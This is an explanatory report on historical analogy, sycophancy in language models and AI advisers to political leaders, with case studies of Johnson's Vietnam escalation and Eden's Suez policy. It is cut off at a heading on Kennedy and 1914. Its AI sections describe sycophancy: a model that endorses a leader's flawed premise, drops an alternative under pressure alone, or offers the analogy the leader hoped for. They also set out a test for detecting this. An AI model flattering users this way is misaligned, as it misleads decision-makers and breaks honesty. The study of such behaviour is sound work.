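# Historical Analogy, Sycophancy and AI Advisers to Political Leaders

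## What historical analogies, AI advisers and sycophancy are

A historical analogy is an inference that a present situation that resembles a past one in some respects will also resemble it in others. Political leaders often reason this way when a crisis is new and they have little information. They can now ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to suggest the comparison. Language models tend to agree with their users, a tendency called sycophancy, so a model may suggest the comparison the leader was hoping for.

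The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warned in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, an essay for TIME, of a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases and return their own assumptions to them with "the authority of objective analysis". Yarhi-Milo is dean of Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, which describes her research as mainly about how leaders make decisions about the use of force. She is claiming both that the model repeats a leader's assumptions and that the leader then gives them more weight because they seem to come from a neutral source. The first claim could be true without the second. A leader who knows that chatbots flatter might discount the flattery, so evidence that models agree with their users doesn't show that they change what leaders do.

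In this report, the principal is the person who receives the advice and makes the decision, and the principal's leaning is the option he or she favours beforehand. An AI adviser is a language model that someone consults on what to decide, whether a public chatbot or a system built for government. Any adviser, human or AI, ratifies the leaning by endorsing it and challenges it by testing it against contrary evidence and cases.

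In January 2026, an article in Lawfare, an American national security publication, answered the objection that no president would ask a machine such grave questions. It argued that the idea seems less absurd given what people, including national security officials, already use AI for. According to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), which relays one anonymous official's account, Donald Trump had by then asked the chatbot Grok about a coming operation in Venezuela.

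Most public concern has been about the machine taking over. A Korean journalist asked the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, how anyone could tell whether a president with an AI assistant was still in control or merely endorsing its conclusion. Bryson saw no simple way to monitor whether AI is used well, and emphasized surrounding powerful people with a network that holds them to account. Yarhi-Milo has the opposite worry, that the president endorses a conclusion from the machine that was the president's own to begin with, and this may be harder to spot.

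### How an analogy works

Students often first learn about the atom by comparing it to the solar system. In this comparison, electrons revolve around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, so students can use what they know about planets to reason about electrons. The solar system is the source of the analogy and the atom is its target. In a historical analogy, the source case is the past event and the target case is the present situation.

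The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, set out rules for what people carry over from one situation to another when they draw an analogy. They carry over relations between objects, not the objects' own attributes. Someone who compares an atom to the solar system, for example, does not conclude that the nucleus is hot and yellow like the sun. Among relations, people favour those that belong to a connected system, typically a causal one, over isolated ones. The rules depend only on how a person's knowledge is organised, not on its subject, so they can apply to wars as well as atoms.

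A prime minister whose large neighbour has massed troops on the border of a small ally and is demanding a province might use 1938 or July 1914 as a source case. In 1938, Britain and France let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia at the Munich conference, and Germany occupied Prague six months later. In July 1914, several European powers mobilised, each partly for fear of being caught unready, and each mobilisation alarmed other powers into mobilising. If the neighbour is a dictator who claims to be protecting a minority across the border, the present crisis has a strong surface similarity to 1938, meaning a likeness in people, places and other visible features. Structural similarity is likeness in the causal relations between the parts. On the usual reading of 1938, concessions failed because Germany wanted more than it admitted, whereas on a common reading of 1914, shows of firmness failed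 because they frightened an opponent who was already afraid. Which case fits the present crisis depends on the neighbour's motives, which surface similarity does not establish.

Finding the right source case takes three operations. Retrieval brings possible cases to mind, mapping lines one of them up with the target, and matching picks the best among several. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, a comparison of people and language models on business problems, illustrates all three with a drone manufacturer considering charging by the flight hour instead of selling its drones. Razors and blades come to mind first, since both businesses pair a durable product with recurring income. Mapping shows that the razor company earns its margin on the blades, whereas maintenance and spare parts would mostly be a cost for the drone maker. Rolls-Royce's practice of charging airlines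 for jet engines by the hour fits better, because there too the manufacturer keeps ownership, bears the operating risk and earns in proportion to use. But this case is less likely to come to mind, so a manager who stops at the first satisfactory comparison would miss it.

The same work represents each situation as a network, with nodes for its main elements and links for the causal influences between them. $G_T$ is the true network of the target, $g_T$ is the decision-maker's picture of it, and $g_i$ is the decision-maker's picture of a past case $i$. Surface similarity is an overlap of nodes, and structural similarity is an overlap in the pattern of links. A past case is useful if $g_i$ approximates $G_T$ better than both $g_T$ and a randomly drawn network do.

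Nobody can look at $G_T$, so leaders and advisers compare past cases with $g_T$, the picture they already have. Suppose the prime minister wants to send troops, and describes the crisis by listing the neighbour's threats and leaving out its fears. The best match to that description may well be 1938. An adviser could find that match honestly and still give the prime minister a comparison that the description had already determined.

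Holyoak and Thagard (1997), in *The Analogical Mind*, offered a different account, in which the pressures of similarity, structure and purpose together shape an analogy. In their example, a small boy, Aaron, drew an analogy between two injuries to people he loved. He was guided by the shared relation, an injury to a loved one, and did not simply pair his mother with herself, although she figured in both situations and that would have been the closest match between individuals. Purpose is what the person wants the analogy for. It can legitimately influence the choice of analogy, since someone looking for a way out of a crisis should attend to the features that bear on getting out. But it can also bias the choice, because someone who wants to defend a decision may pick a different past case from someone who is still trying to make one. Holyoak and Thagard counted politics among the settings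 where all three pressures operate.

People seem to be poor at retrieving useful analogies. Reviewing the experimental work in *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) reported that people often fail to recall a relevant case even when it is demonstrably in their memory, and that what they do recall tends to share surface features with the problem at hand. She added that other researchers later disputed these generalisations. The research conditions also differ from those in which political leaders make decisions. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* notes that laboratory studies typically give participants a single source, so they have nothing to choose between, while observations in natural settings record the analogies people used without showing whether better ones were available. A head of government has staff to widen the search, and perhaps decades of experience to draw on.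 The same terms can describe how leaders use analogies, but their error rates may differ.

Two measures from information retrieval, precision and recall, describe how well an adviser searches for analogies. Precision is the share of proposed analogies that are valid, and recall is the share of valid analogies that the adviser proposes. Suppose five past crises share the causal structure of the present one. An adviser who names twenty crises, including those five, has perfect recall but only 25% precision. An adviser who names just one of the five has perfect precision but only 20% recall. The long list is riskier for a leader who already strongly favors one course of action, because it probably includes a case that seems to support it.

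### What a language model is

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings, often billions of them. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the settings until it is good at predicting which piece of text comes next. The trained model can continue almost any passage, including one about the causes of the First World War, but it has no particular tendency to help anyone. To make an assistant, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and then on people's judgements of its answers. Commonly, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model (the preference model) to predict those choices, and use its scores as a reward. The score usually comes from the preference model rather than the person in the conversation, so Arianna Huffington's summary in a January 2026 column for TIME, that the happier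 the user is, the higher the reward, is too simple. But it does show why people might suspect this stage of training of making assistants agreeable.

Language models are well suited to retrieving analogies because they can detect similarity between the wording of a request and patterns in the text they learned from, which covers far more history than any aide has read. Similarity is necessary for a good analogy but not sufficient, as the drone maker's case showed. The model also draws on everything in the request. If the prime minister writes "I think we must stand firm; what does this remind you of?", the model produces its reply from the words about standing firm as well as from the troop movements. Bryson pointed out that when a chatbot cites a source, there is no reason to believe that the answer came from that part of its data, although a reader can still check whether the source supports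 it.

### When agreement becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's shift towards a user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy or the user's real interests. Researchers have often measured it as agreement with false statements, or as backing down under pressure. A group at Duke University, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argued that both measures miss the subtler cases, and proposed a test with three conditions, all of which an answer must meet before it counts as sycophantic:

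1. There is a cue: the user expresses a belief, preference, assumption or self-image, openly or by implication. A leading question is enough, and so is an assumption phrased as a fact.
2. The answer shifts towards the cue or aligns with it. It may do so silently, by proceeding as though the premise were true. A polite or friendly tone does not count.
3. The shift makes the answer worse in some material way, for instance in its facts, its scrutiny of the premise, its statement of uncertainty, its consistency, or the completeness of the alternatives it offers.

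Here is how the test would sort some possible exchanges in the border crisis.

| What the prime minister says | What the adviser does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "This is 1938 again, isn't it?" | Agrees and mentions no other case | Sycophantic: the relevant alternatives are missing |
| "This is 1938 again, isn't it?" | Compares 1938 with 1914, finds 1938 the closer fit and says where it breaks down | Not sycophantic: it agrees, and nothing is lost |
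| "Are you sure about 1914?" | Drops 1914, though it has learned nothing new | Sycophantic: the answer moved under pressure alone |
| "We have now intercepted the neighbour's plans to take the whole country" | Moves from 1914 to 1938 | Not sycophantic: it updates on evidence |
| "What does this resemble?" | Names a poor match | Not sycophantic: a plain error, with no cue behind it |

The second row matters most for a leader who happens to be right. Suppose the neighbour has already taken one province, promised to stop there and broken the promise. The prime minister says that this looks like 1938, and the adviser, having weighed the alternatives, agrees. An adviser who invented an objection to seem independent would give worse advice. Li and colleagues' proposed test allows genuine agreement, warmth and appropriate empathy. But their definition does not require a factual error, so an adviser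 that endorsed the 1938 analogy without examining it could still fail the third condition, even if the analogy turned out to be right.

Li and colleagues list premise endorsement among the forms of sycophancy, in which the model accepts a flawed assumption and builds on it. This is probably the form to watch for with analogies. A prime minister who asks "Given that this is another Munich, how quickly should we move?" assumes that the analogy holds, and an adviser can answer accurately about timetables without questioning that assumption.

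The third condition is also the hardest to apply, because history offers no agreed set of correct answers. Historians still disagree about 1914, for example. The Duke group tested the scheme on only 48 items and describes the trial as preliminary. One way to test an adviser without knowing the correct answer is to present the same facts twice, with opposite leanings stated, and compare the responses. If the adviser tells a prime minister who wants to send troops that the best match is 1938, and tells one who wants to negotiate that it is 1914, at least one of them has not been given the best match. An adviser that named 1938 both times would pass the test but might still be wrong, and a leader who states a leaning may fairly want help with carrying it out. The method is not limited to ordinary users, and a government could run it on its own system, with its own crises.

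### From a question to a decision

A leader usually has a past event in mind before asking anyone for advice. That event may shape the leader's reasoning, as the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argued past events did in the American decision to fight in Vietnam, or the leader may cite it only to support a choice made on other grounds. Human advisers hear the comparison next, and they have their own reasons to endorse it. If the leader then consults an AI model, the wording of the question may reflect the leader's preference. The model retrieves possible historical cases and selects among them, and its training may bias that selection towards the case the leader seems to want.

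A flattering analogy may not change what a leader does. The leader may ignore it, or may already have been going to do the same thing, in which case it adds confidence and perhaps a line for a speech. If it would change the decision, its effect depends on whether someone can challenge it. Governments have long tried to provide such challenges by assigning staff to argue the other side, and an AI adviser could be set to look for historical cases that count against what the leader is inclined to do.

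## How analogies shaped the American decision to fight in Vietnam

While Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to send American troops to fight in Vietnam, George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, repeatedly warned him that the United States was heading for the kind of defeat France had suffered there in 1954. Johnson's other senior advisers mostly preferred comparisons with Munich and with Korea, where American troops had gone to war in 1950 to save a non-communist South from a communist North. Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), the best-known study of how these comparisons influenced the decision, draws on interviews with senior officials and on declassified records. It concludes that the officials used analogies to work out what to do, not merely to defend their decision afterwards.

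In 1965 Johnson made two main decisions about Vietnam. He approved a bombing campaign against the North in February, and in July he decided to send a large army. At the start of the year South Vietnam was losing to the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas whom North Vietnam supported, and the official American role was to advise and assist. In late January McGeorge Bundy (1965), the national security adviser, told Johnson in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that he and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could no longer carry out this policy in silence and let the president think they saw real hope in it. After an attack on an American base in February, Bundy proposed a policy of "sustained reprisal" from the air, in a memorandum that the historian KC Johnson excerpts in *Vietnam & Cold War*. In March two battalions of Marines landed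 to protect an airbase that supported the bombing. They were the first American ground combat troops on the Asian mainland since Korea, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, a chapter of the Defense Department's secret history of the war.

### Six uses of an analogy

In Khong's framework, leaders use a historical analogy to define the situation, assess what is at stake and work out a response. They then use it to evaluate the options by predicting each one's chances of success, judging whether it is morally right and identifying its dangers.

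According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, said at the White House on 21 July 1965 that he thought staying out of Vietnam carried a greater risk of a third world war than going in. He saw a "similarity to our indolence at Munich" and feared that another weak response to aggression would lead to another world war.

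This is roughly what officials could take from each of the three analogies in 1965:

| Task | Korea, 1950–53 | Munich, 1938 | Dien Bien Phu, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | A communist North is attacking a separate state in the South | An aggressor is testing whether anyone will resist | A foreign army is fighting a revolution with nationalist support |
| Assess the stakes | The containment of communism in Asia, and America's word | World peace, since a small surrender leads to a large war | Smaller than they seem: a great power can survive leaving |
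| Suggest a prescription | Send troops to defend the South | Resist now | Negotiate and leave before the commitment grows |
| Predict the chances | Good: intervention saved South Korea | Good, on the assumption that firmness would have stopped Hitler | Poor: a large modern army failed |
| Judge the morality | Defending a victim of aggression is right | Giving way is a betrayal | Doubtful: the outsider may look like a colonial power |
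| Warn of dangers | China may enter if the war threatens the North | Appeasement brings a worse war later | A long war, falling support at home and humiliation |

Dien Bien Phu was the French fortress whose fall in May 1954 hastened France's withdrawal. Ball relied on this analogy most, but he did not use all of it. He told Johnson in July that his doubts were not about the morality of the American position.

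The Munich analogy addressed the stakes in Vietnam much more than the means of fighting there. In a private note quoted in Khong's *Beware of Munich* (2021), Johnson wrote, "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." Someone who reasons this way concludes that the United States must resist, but could as easily recommend a million troops as a hundred thousand. The analogy's prediction that resistance will succeed is also hard to test, because it depends on what Hitler would have done if Britain had stood firm in 1938. Khong points out that this is part of the analogy's appeal, since its users can supply the outcome they expect.

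### Why Korea favoured graduated force

Khong's most ambitious claim is that analogies explain which of several options Johnson chose in Vietnam. *Analogies at War* sets out three options for the air war in early 1965: occasional retaliation, massive continuous bombing (the "fast squeeze") and gradually heavier bombing (the "slow squeeze"). It lists five for the ground war in July: withdrawing, continuing as before, sending about 100,000 more troops, attacking with the heavy bombers of Strategic Air Command, or calling up the reserves and declaring a national emergency. Johnson chose the slow squeeze in February and the 100,000 troops in July.

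The usual explanations of the war are that the United States wanted to contain communism and keep its promises to allies. Khong accepted that these aims could explain why Johnson fought. But a president with only these aims might have been expected to choose a harsher course, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were urging. Khong attributed Johnson's restraint to officials' memories of Korea.

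North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. American and allied troops drove the invaders out by October, then crossed into the North and advanced towards the Chinese border. China sent in a huge army and pushed them back, and the war ended in 1953 with the two sides close to the original border. Officials could learn from this that defending the South works, and that attacking the North brings in China.

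These two lessons rule out both the weakest and the strongest options. Withdrawal, or a few air raids after each attack, would abandon a country that American force could save. An all-out air offensive or a national mobilisation might persuade China that the United States meant to destroy North Vietnam. That leaves applying force in steps, so that Washington can watch China's reaction and stop if it has to.

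The records show that officials worried about China. In July, McNamara wanted to convince the enemy that the odds were against it, if possible without a wider war with China or the Soviet Union, according to his memorandum in the encyclopedia entry *McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara*. On 21 July he told colleagues that the planned force was large enough to make North Vietnam expect an invasion, and that American actions had to show that none was coming. But neither passage mentions Korea. China bordered North Vietnam and had tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, so an official with no memory of Korea might have been just as careful. The fear of China is well documented, but the claim that it came from Korea is partly Khong's inference.

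*Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, dated January 1966, warned that sustained bombing of the North would more than likely lead to war with China, and cited the Korean War as evidence of how much China would tolerate. The analogy may have helped Johnson avoid a much larger war, even if it misled him about his chances in the South. China sent anti-aircraft and engineering troops to North Vietnam but never sent an army to fight the Americans on the ground.

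### Ball's dissent and the French analogy

Ball had been making his case since 1961, when he told President Kennedy that a first commitment of combat troops would lead to 300,000 men in the paddies and jungles within five years. Kennedy told him he was crazy. The number of American troops in Vietnam passed 300,000 in 1966.

In the autumn of 1964 Ball wrote a much longer attack on the policy. In an oral history published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, he described dictating through the night until he had about 75 pages. He sent copies to McNamara, Bundy and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and recalled that McNamara was horrified. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the memorandum, dated 5 October, compared four options: continuing as before, taking over the war, bombing the North and seeking a political settlement.

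Ball directly attacked the Korean analogy. In Korea, he wrote, the United States had a clear United Nations mandate and fought beside troops from many other countries. South Korea had a stable government, and its people were newly independent and ready to fight, whereas the Vietnamese had been at war for almost twenty years. The Korean War began when about 100,000 soldiers crossed an established border, while South Vietnam faced only a slow infiltration, and many countries regarded the conflict there as an internal rebellion.

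These are mostly differences in causal structure. An army can push an invader back across a border and then defend the line, which is how intervention saved South Korea. A rebellion has no such line, and foreign troops cannot easily provide a government that people will support. So even if Vietnam resembled Korea in every visible respect, what made intervention work in Korea might have been missing. Johnson seems to have read the memorandum only in late February 1965, after he had approved the bombing.

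Ball offered the French war as a better guide. By the summer of 1965, he based his argument on the features of that war that he thought had beaten France and would beat the United States. In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, a memorandum of 1 July, Ball (1965) argued that no one had shown that a white ground force of any size could win a guerrilla war in jungle, among people who refused to cooperate with it and so gave the other side better intelligence. He also predicted that the commitment would grow, because once the United States had suffered heavy casualties, it could not stop short of its full aims without humiliation. He thought humiliation was more likely than achieving those aims. He therefore wanted to accept the short-term damage of a compromise while the United States could still choose one.

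Bundy had rejected the French comparison the day before, in *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965), a memorandum reprinted by the teaching site Digital History. He wrote that France was a colonial power trying to restore its rule and never offered the Vietnamese a non-communist independence, whereas the United States had come at the request of South Vietnamese governments. France was also so divided at home that its parliament never allowed conscripts to serve in the war, while a poll that week found that 62% of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of Vietnam. Bundy concluded that the two situations were only superficially similar.

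Bundy and Ball disagreed about why France had lost. Bundy thought it lost because it was a colonial power with no will to continue, in which case the United States could reasonably expect to do better. Ball thought it lost because a foreign army could not find guerrillas whom the villagers were hiding, and the Americans' better motives would not help much with that.

But Bundy's comparison is flawed, as his own memorandum shows. France had been fighting for seven years, while the United States was near the beginning of its ground war. Division in France was partly a result of the long war, so the absence of similar division in the United States in June 1965 was weak evidence that it would not appear later. The same poll found that 32% of Americans already thought the country might be in a land war it could not win. Bundy's military figures are not very reassuring either. He gave the French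 side 470,000 men against 350,000, about 1.3 to 1, and the Americans and South Vietnamese 320,000 against as many as 194,000, about 1.6 to 1. The second ratio excludes North Vietnam's regular army, which he put at over 300,000 and described as "in the background". With that army included, the American side was outnumbered, although the United States could send more troops too.

When Johnson's advisers met on 21 July, Ball asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid large battles, as they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that the Viet Cong would have to fight somewhere if the Americans kept harassing them. The notes contain no other mention of the French war. In the afternoon Ball cited the Korean War as a warning. He showed Johnson a chart of casualties and public opinion during that war, and argued that as losses mounted in Vietnam, the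 pressure to strike at the heart of the North would become very great.

Ball's colleagues answered mainly by warning about the consequences of leaving. Bundy granted that much of Ball's argument was correct, but said it gave no weight to the enemy's losses and would mean a radical change of policy without evidence that it was needed. Rusk feared there was no knowing where the communist world would stop if it saw the United States abandon a commitment. Lodge brought up Munich. Johnson asked whether other countries would call Uncle Sam a paper tiger. He also asked why North Vietnam would not match another 100,000 American troops with 100,000 of its own, and Wheeler replied that larger enemy units would be easier to destroy.

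### The psychology of the first case recalled

Khong thought these officials used history badly for reasons that apply to people in general. He built on two earlier books. In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the historian Ernest May argued that American policymakers are often influenced by what they believe history teaches, but ordinarily use history badly. They tend to seize on the first analogy that comes to mind, without looking for others or asking how it might mislead them. May also believed they could learn to do better, and he later worked out procedures for this with the political scientist Richard Neustadt.

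Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders learn most from events that they experienced firsthand, that happened early in their adult lives or careers, and that had large consequences for them or their country. He also thought that leaders focus too much on what happened and too little on why. A leader who remembers that a policy worked will be tempted to repeat it, even if it worked because of circumstances that have since changed.

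Khong connected these observations to a finding from experimental psychology called the availability heuristic, which is people's tendency to judge something likely or relevant partly by how easily it comes to mind. Korea came to mind easily for Johnson's advisers. Rusk had been the State Department's senior official for the Far East when that war began. Like Vietnam, Korea was an Asian country divided along a line of latitude, with a communist North backed by China and the Soviet Union and a non-communist South that depended on the United States. Khong argued that these surface similarities made the analogy seem apt and drew attention away from the differences that Ball listed.

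Ball's history fits the theory just as well. As a lawyer in the 1950s he had worked for the French government, and he had repeatedly heard French officials explain why they were about to win in Indochina. Johnson's best-known dissenter seems to have started from a different case than his colleagues, rather than to have searched history more widely. If so, an adviser's disagreement may depend on what he or she happens to have lived through, and a group of advisers with similar careers may all miss the same analogy.

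Khong argued that the Korean and Munich analogies survived criticism because an analogy, once adopted, works as a schema, a stored structure of knowledge that people apply to new information. A schema helps people fill gaps and interpret what is ambiguous, but it also leads them to notice what fits and discount what does not. Ball had set out the differences from Korea in October 1964, and the Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield, repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich, but neither changed the president's mind.

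This kind of persistence is hard to tell from ordinary disagreement. Officials may have considered Ball's list and decided that the differences mattered less than he supposed. Bundy's reply to the French analogy shows that at least one of them could examine a comparison in detail. Evidence that officials tested the unwelcome analogy harder than the one they already relied on would support Khong. Bundy's memorandum, with its troop counts and opinion polls, is consistent with that, but it is also consistent with Bundy defending a policy he already preferred.

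Most of the experiments behind the availability heuristic and schema theory, like the laboratory work on retrieval, tested volunteers in conditions unlike a leader's. Johnson had months to decide, and one of his advisers was writing him long memoranda about the alternative. He still chose to fight, which suggests that time and such advice are not sufficient protection, but does not show that his decision involved the same mechanism as in the laboratory.

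### How strong the evidence is

Much of Khong's evidence comes from unusually close to the decision. Officials wrote the memoranda for one another and kept them secret, so they had less reason to cite history for effect than they would in a speech. Johnson's note about Munich is stronger evidence still, because he wrote it to himself. The interviews are weaker evidence, because Khong spoke to the officials about two decades after the decision, when they knew how the war had ended and had had time to settle on an account of their part in it.

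The meeting of 21 July gives Khong's argument limited support. Jack Valenti, an aide to Johnson, took the notes by hand, so they are not a verbatim record. In them, only Ball drew a lesson from the Korean War, and he used it to argue against escalation. When Johnson asked whether pulling out of Vietnam would be like pulling out of Korea, Bundy said the two were not analogous, because Korea had a status quo. The case for Korea's influence therefore has to rest on the many other documents Khong collected, or on the idea that officials had absorbed the analogy so fully that they no longer needed to mention it. That idea could be right, but it would be very hard to disprove.

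Johnson may also have largely decided to send the troops before the meetings took place. On 17 July McNamara's deputy cabled him in Saigon that the president intended at that point to approve them. In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, Johnson described long discussions with his advisers as late as 25 July, and he may have remained open to persuasion. But if he had largely decided by then, what people said in the meetings is poor evidence of why, which is one reason some scholars regard the analogies as justification for the decision rather than a cause of it.

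The restraint that Khong attributed to the Korean analogy has other possible explanations. McNamara recommended calling up 235,000 reservists, and Johnson refused. Francis Bator, who had worked on Johnson's national security staff, argued in 2008 that the president wanted to avoid a public debate about the war because it would endanger the Great Society, his domestic programme. This explains the refusal at least as well as a fear of alarming China does. More simply, Johnson may have chosen a middle course between advisers who wanted to do more and those who wanted to do less. Khong's book is distinctive because it claims to explain the form of the intervention as well as the decision to intervene. I am less confident in that claim than in the more modest one that analogies made withdrawal look more dangerous, and success more likely, than they were.

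One war also can't show how often analogies mislead. Khong wrote in 2021 that specialists have found analogies generally lead policymakers astray, and Jeffrey Record, in an essay for the US Air Force's university, examined the harm from relying too heavily on Munich and on Vietnam, which has itself become a source of analogies. But scholars have more reason to study disasters than decisions that went well. The officials of 1965 were also unusually alike, and most had lived through Munich and Korea as adults. The case is rare direct evidence about a head of government, but leaders in other countries and generations will think of other cases first.

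The longest published dispute about the book concerns how much any study of leaders' reasoning can explain. Duffy (2002), in *Give Structure Its Due*, accepted that an account of the war must consider how officials interpreted their situation, but argued that Khong gave too little weight to what political scientists call structure, the conditions that limit what any leader can do, such as the rivalry between the superpowers. Khong replied that Duffy had not judged the book by the outcomes it set out to explain, and had counted perceptions and personalities as structure. Duffy (2003) responded in *The Agent-Structure Co-Constitution and the Vietnam Commitment Decisions*. The superpower rivalry was much the same for Ball as for Rusk, so it cannot explain why they disagreed, though it may help explain why Ball lost.

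## Do leaders pick the analogies that suit them?

Whether Johnson reasoned from Korea and Munich or only defended himself with them, there is a further possibility. A leader can sincerely believe an analogy and still have settled on it because it favoured what he or she wanted to do. So there are three claims to separate: that analogies guide a leader's choice, that they justify a choice the leader has already made, and that wishes bias which analogies come to mind and seem convincing. They predict different things:

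| Claim | When the analogy appears | Where the leader uses it | What the leader does if shown that it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | Before the leader favours an option | In private as well as in public | Reconsiders the option |
| Justify | After the leader has chosen | Mainly in speeches, and in messages to people who need persuading | Finds another analogy and keeps the policy |
| Bias | After the leader has a leaning, but perhaps before the decision | In private too, because the leader believes it | Defends the analogy, and examines unwelcome ones more harshly |

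All three can be true of the same leader at different moments. Guidance and bias are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the leader uses the analogy sincerely and before deciding. To separate them, a historian has to know what the leader wanted before the analogy came up, and records rarely go back that far.

The difference matters to advisers. If analogies guide a leader's thinking, a better analogy might change the leader's mind. A leader who only wants a justification will use the adviser to help argue for a decision already made. A leader whose wishes have biased the search for analogies may sincerely believe the question is still open.

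### What makes an analogy flattering

An analogy flatters a leader if it casts them as the one who saw a danger that others ignored, or if it implies that the option they already prefer will work. The Munich analogy casts anyone who wants to fight as the one who saw the danger. The journalist James Fallows observed before the invasion of Iraq that talk of Munich made doubters look like Neville Chamberlain and supporters like Winston Churchill, according to Mumford's *Parallels, prescience and the past* (2015). A columnist in The American Conservative, a magazine generally hostile to foreign interventions, similarly complained that hawks like comparisons with the 1930s because these present their preference as bold opposition to appeasement. The Cuban missile crisis analogy implies to a president who wants to impose a blockade that it will work, since the blockade of 1962 seemed to succeed.

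Leaders can also choose which lesson to draw from a past event. FPRI (2016), an American foreign policy institute, pointed out that both hawks and doves invoke Vietnam when they argue about new interventions, and that historians still disagree about whether the United States could have fought that war more successfully. By 2007 critics of the Iraq war had been comparing it to Vietnam for years. George W. Bush used the same comparison in a speech to veterans to argue against leaving too soon, saying that this time the enemy would follow the Americans home. Counting which past events leaders mention would therefore miss some of the ways they select analogies.

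### Eden and Suez

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company, whose shareholders were mostly British or French. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wanted to recover the canal and get rid of Nasser. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt so that they could intervene while posing as peacemakers. Their troops landed on 5 November and had to stop almost at once, largely because of American pressure on the pound.

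Comparisons with the 1930s flattered Eden, who had resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 after falling out with Chamberlain over how to deal with Mussolini. His record was less impressive than that suggests. A review in The New York Review of Books describes him as initially well disposed to Hitler and calls the issue on which he resigned vague and trivial.

The Munich analogy could also have embarrassed Eden. In the early 1950s he negotiated the withdrawal of British troops from their base beside the Suez Canal. During the talks Churchill, then prime minister, said that "he never knew before that Munich was situated on the Nile", according to a biography quoted in the blog post *he was determined not to find himself* (2019). Churchill was casting Eden as the appeaser. The last troops left in June 1956, and when Eden used the analogy himself, he started from Nasser's nationalisation of the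 canal a month later.

Eden wanted Nasser gone well before the nationalisation. On 1 March, after Jordan dismissed the British general who commanded its army, Eden telephoned Anthony Nutting, a Foreign Office minister, and screamed that he wanted Nasser destroyed, even if anarchy followed in Egypt. Nutting described the call thirty years later to the historian Peter Hennessy, who recounts it in *The Colonel and the Drawing Room* (1996). Nutting had resigned over Suez, so he is not a neutral witness. But Eden also wrote to President Eisenhower in March that appeasing Nasser would achieve nothing, which shows he already connected Nasser with the 1930s.

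The Cabinet agreed to use force as a last resort on 27 July, the day after Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal. According to the minutes, ministers accepted that their legal case was weak, since Nasser had done little more than buy out the shareholders, and concluded that Britain must argue on wider international grounds. Eden wrote to Eisenhower the same day about Western influence in the Middle East and about oil, of which Britain had six weeks' reserves. Spartacus Educational's *Suez Crisis* reproduces passages from the minutes and the letter, and none of them mentions the 1930s, although Cabinet minutes leave out much of what ministers say.

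Eden then used the comparison prominently in his messages to Eisenhower, whose support he needed, but he kept changing it. In early August he wrote that he had "never thought Nasser a Hitler", because Nasser had no warlike people behind him, but that the parallel with Mussolini was close. In early September he compared the seizure of the canal to the carefully planned steps by which Hitler had established himself. He warned that the argument for waiting until Nasser's intentions were proven had also prevailed in 1936, when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland unopposed. Around the start of October, in *Message From Prime Minister Eden to President Eisenhower*, he returned to Mussolini, writing that Nasser was in Russian hands "just as Mussolini was in Hitler's".

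These statements don't quite contradict one another, since Eden was comparing the strength behind the two men in August and their methods in September. Still, he changed the analogy but not his policy, and the final version appealed directly to an American president's main concern.

Between the first two versions, Eisenhower warned Eden that he did not see how force could succeed. In *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden*, sent on 2 September, he wrote that Western Europe's economy could not long survive a prolonged campaign and the loss of Middle Eastern oil. He also warned that the peoples of the region would unite against the West, perhaps for generations, and that even governments that wanted Nasser weakened said they would have to support him. Eden included the Hitler comparison in his reply. Eisenhower then wrote that he did not dispute Eden's estimate of Nasser's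 intentions, but thought his forecast of how a long dispute would affect the Arabs was "a picture too dark", as History Learning Site quotes him. The two men disagreed mostly about the consequences of using force in Egypt, and Hitler's career was poor evidence about those.

All this fits the claim that Eden used the analogy as justification, but it does not show that he was insincere. His memoirs took the lessons of the 1930s as their theme, and a review of them in The Spectator (1960) argued that the politicians of 1956 were so obsessed with not repeating the earlier mistake that they failed to notice how different the new situation was. If so, the analogy influenced Eden's decisions and misled him. His beliefs about the 1930s and his hostility to Nasser both predated the crisis, and the records do not show which did more to produce the other. His hostility also had other sources. Hennessy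 reports that Eden felt Nasser had personally betrayed him after the agreement over the base.

People could also draw the comparison without supporting an invasion. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the opposition, told the House of Commons on 2 August that Nasser's conduct was familiar from Mussolini and Hitler before the war. He then wrote to Eden that nothing Nasser had done so far justified an armed attack. According to an essay in The Conversation, Eden's error was in what he decided to do about Nasser, not in the comparison itself.

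### Kennedy and 1914

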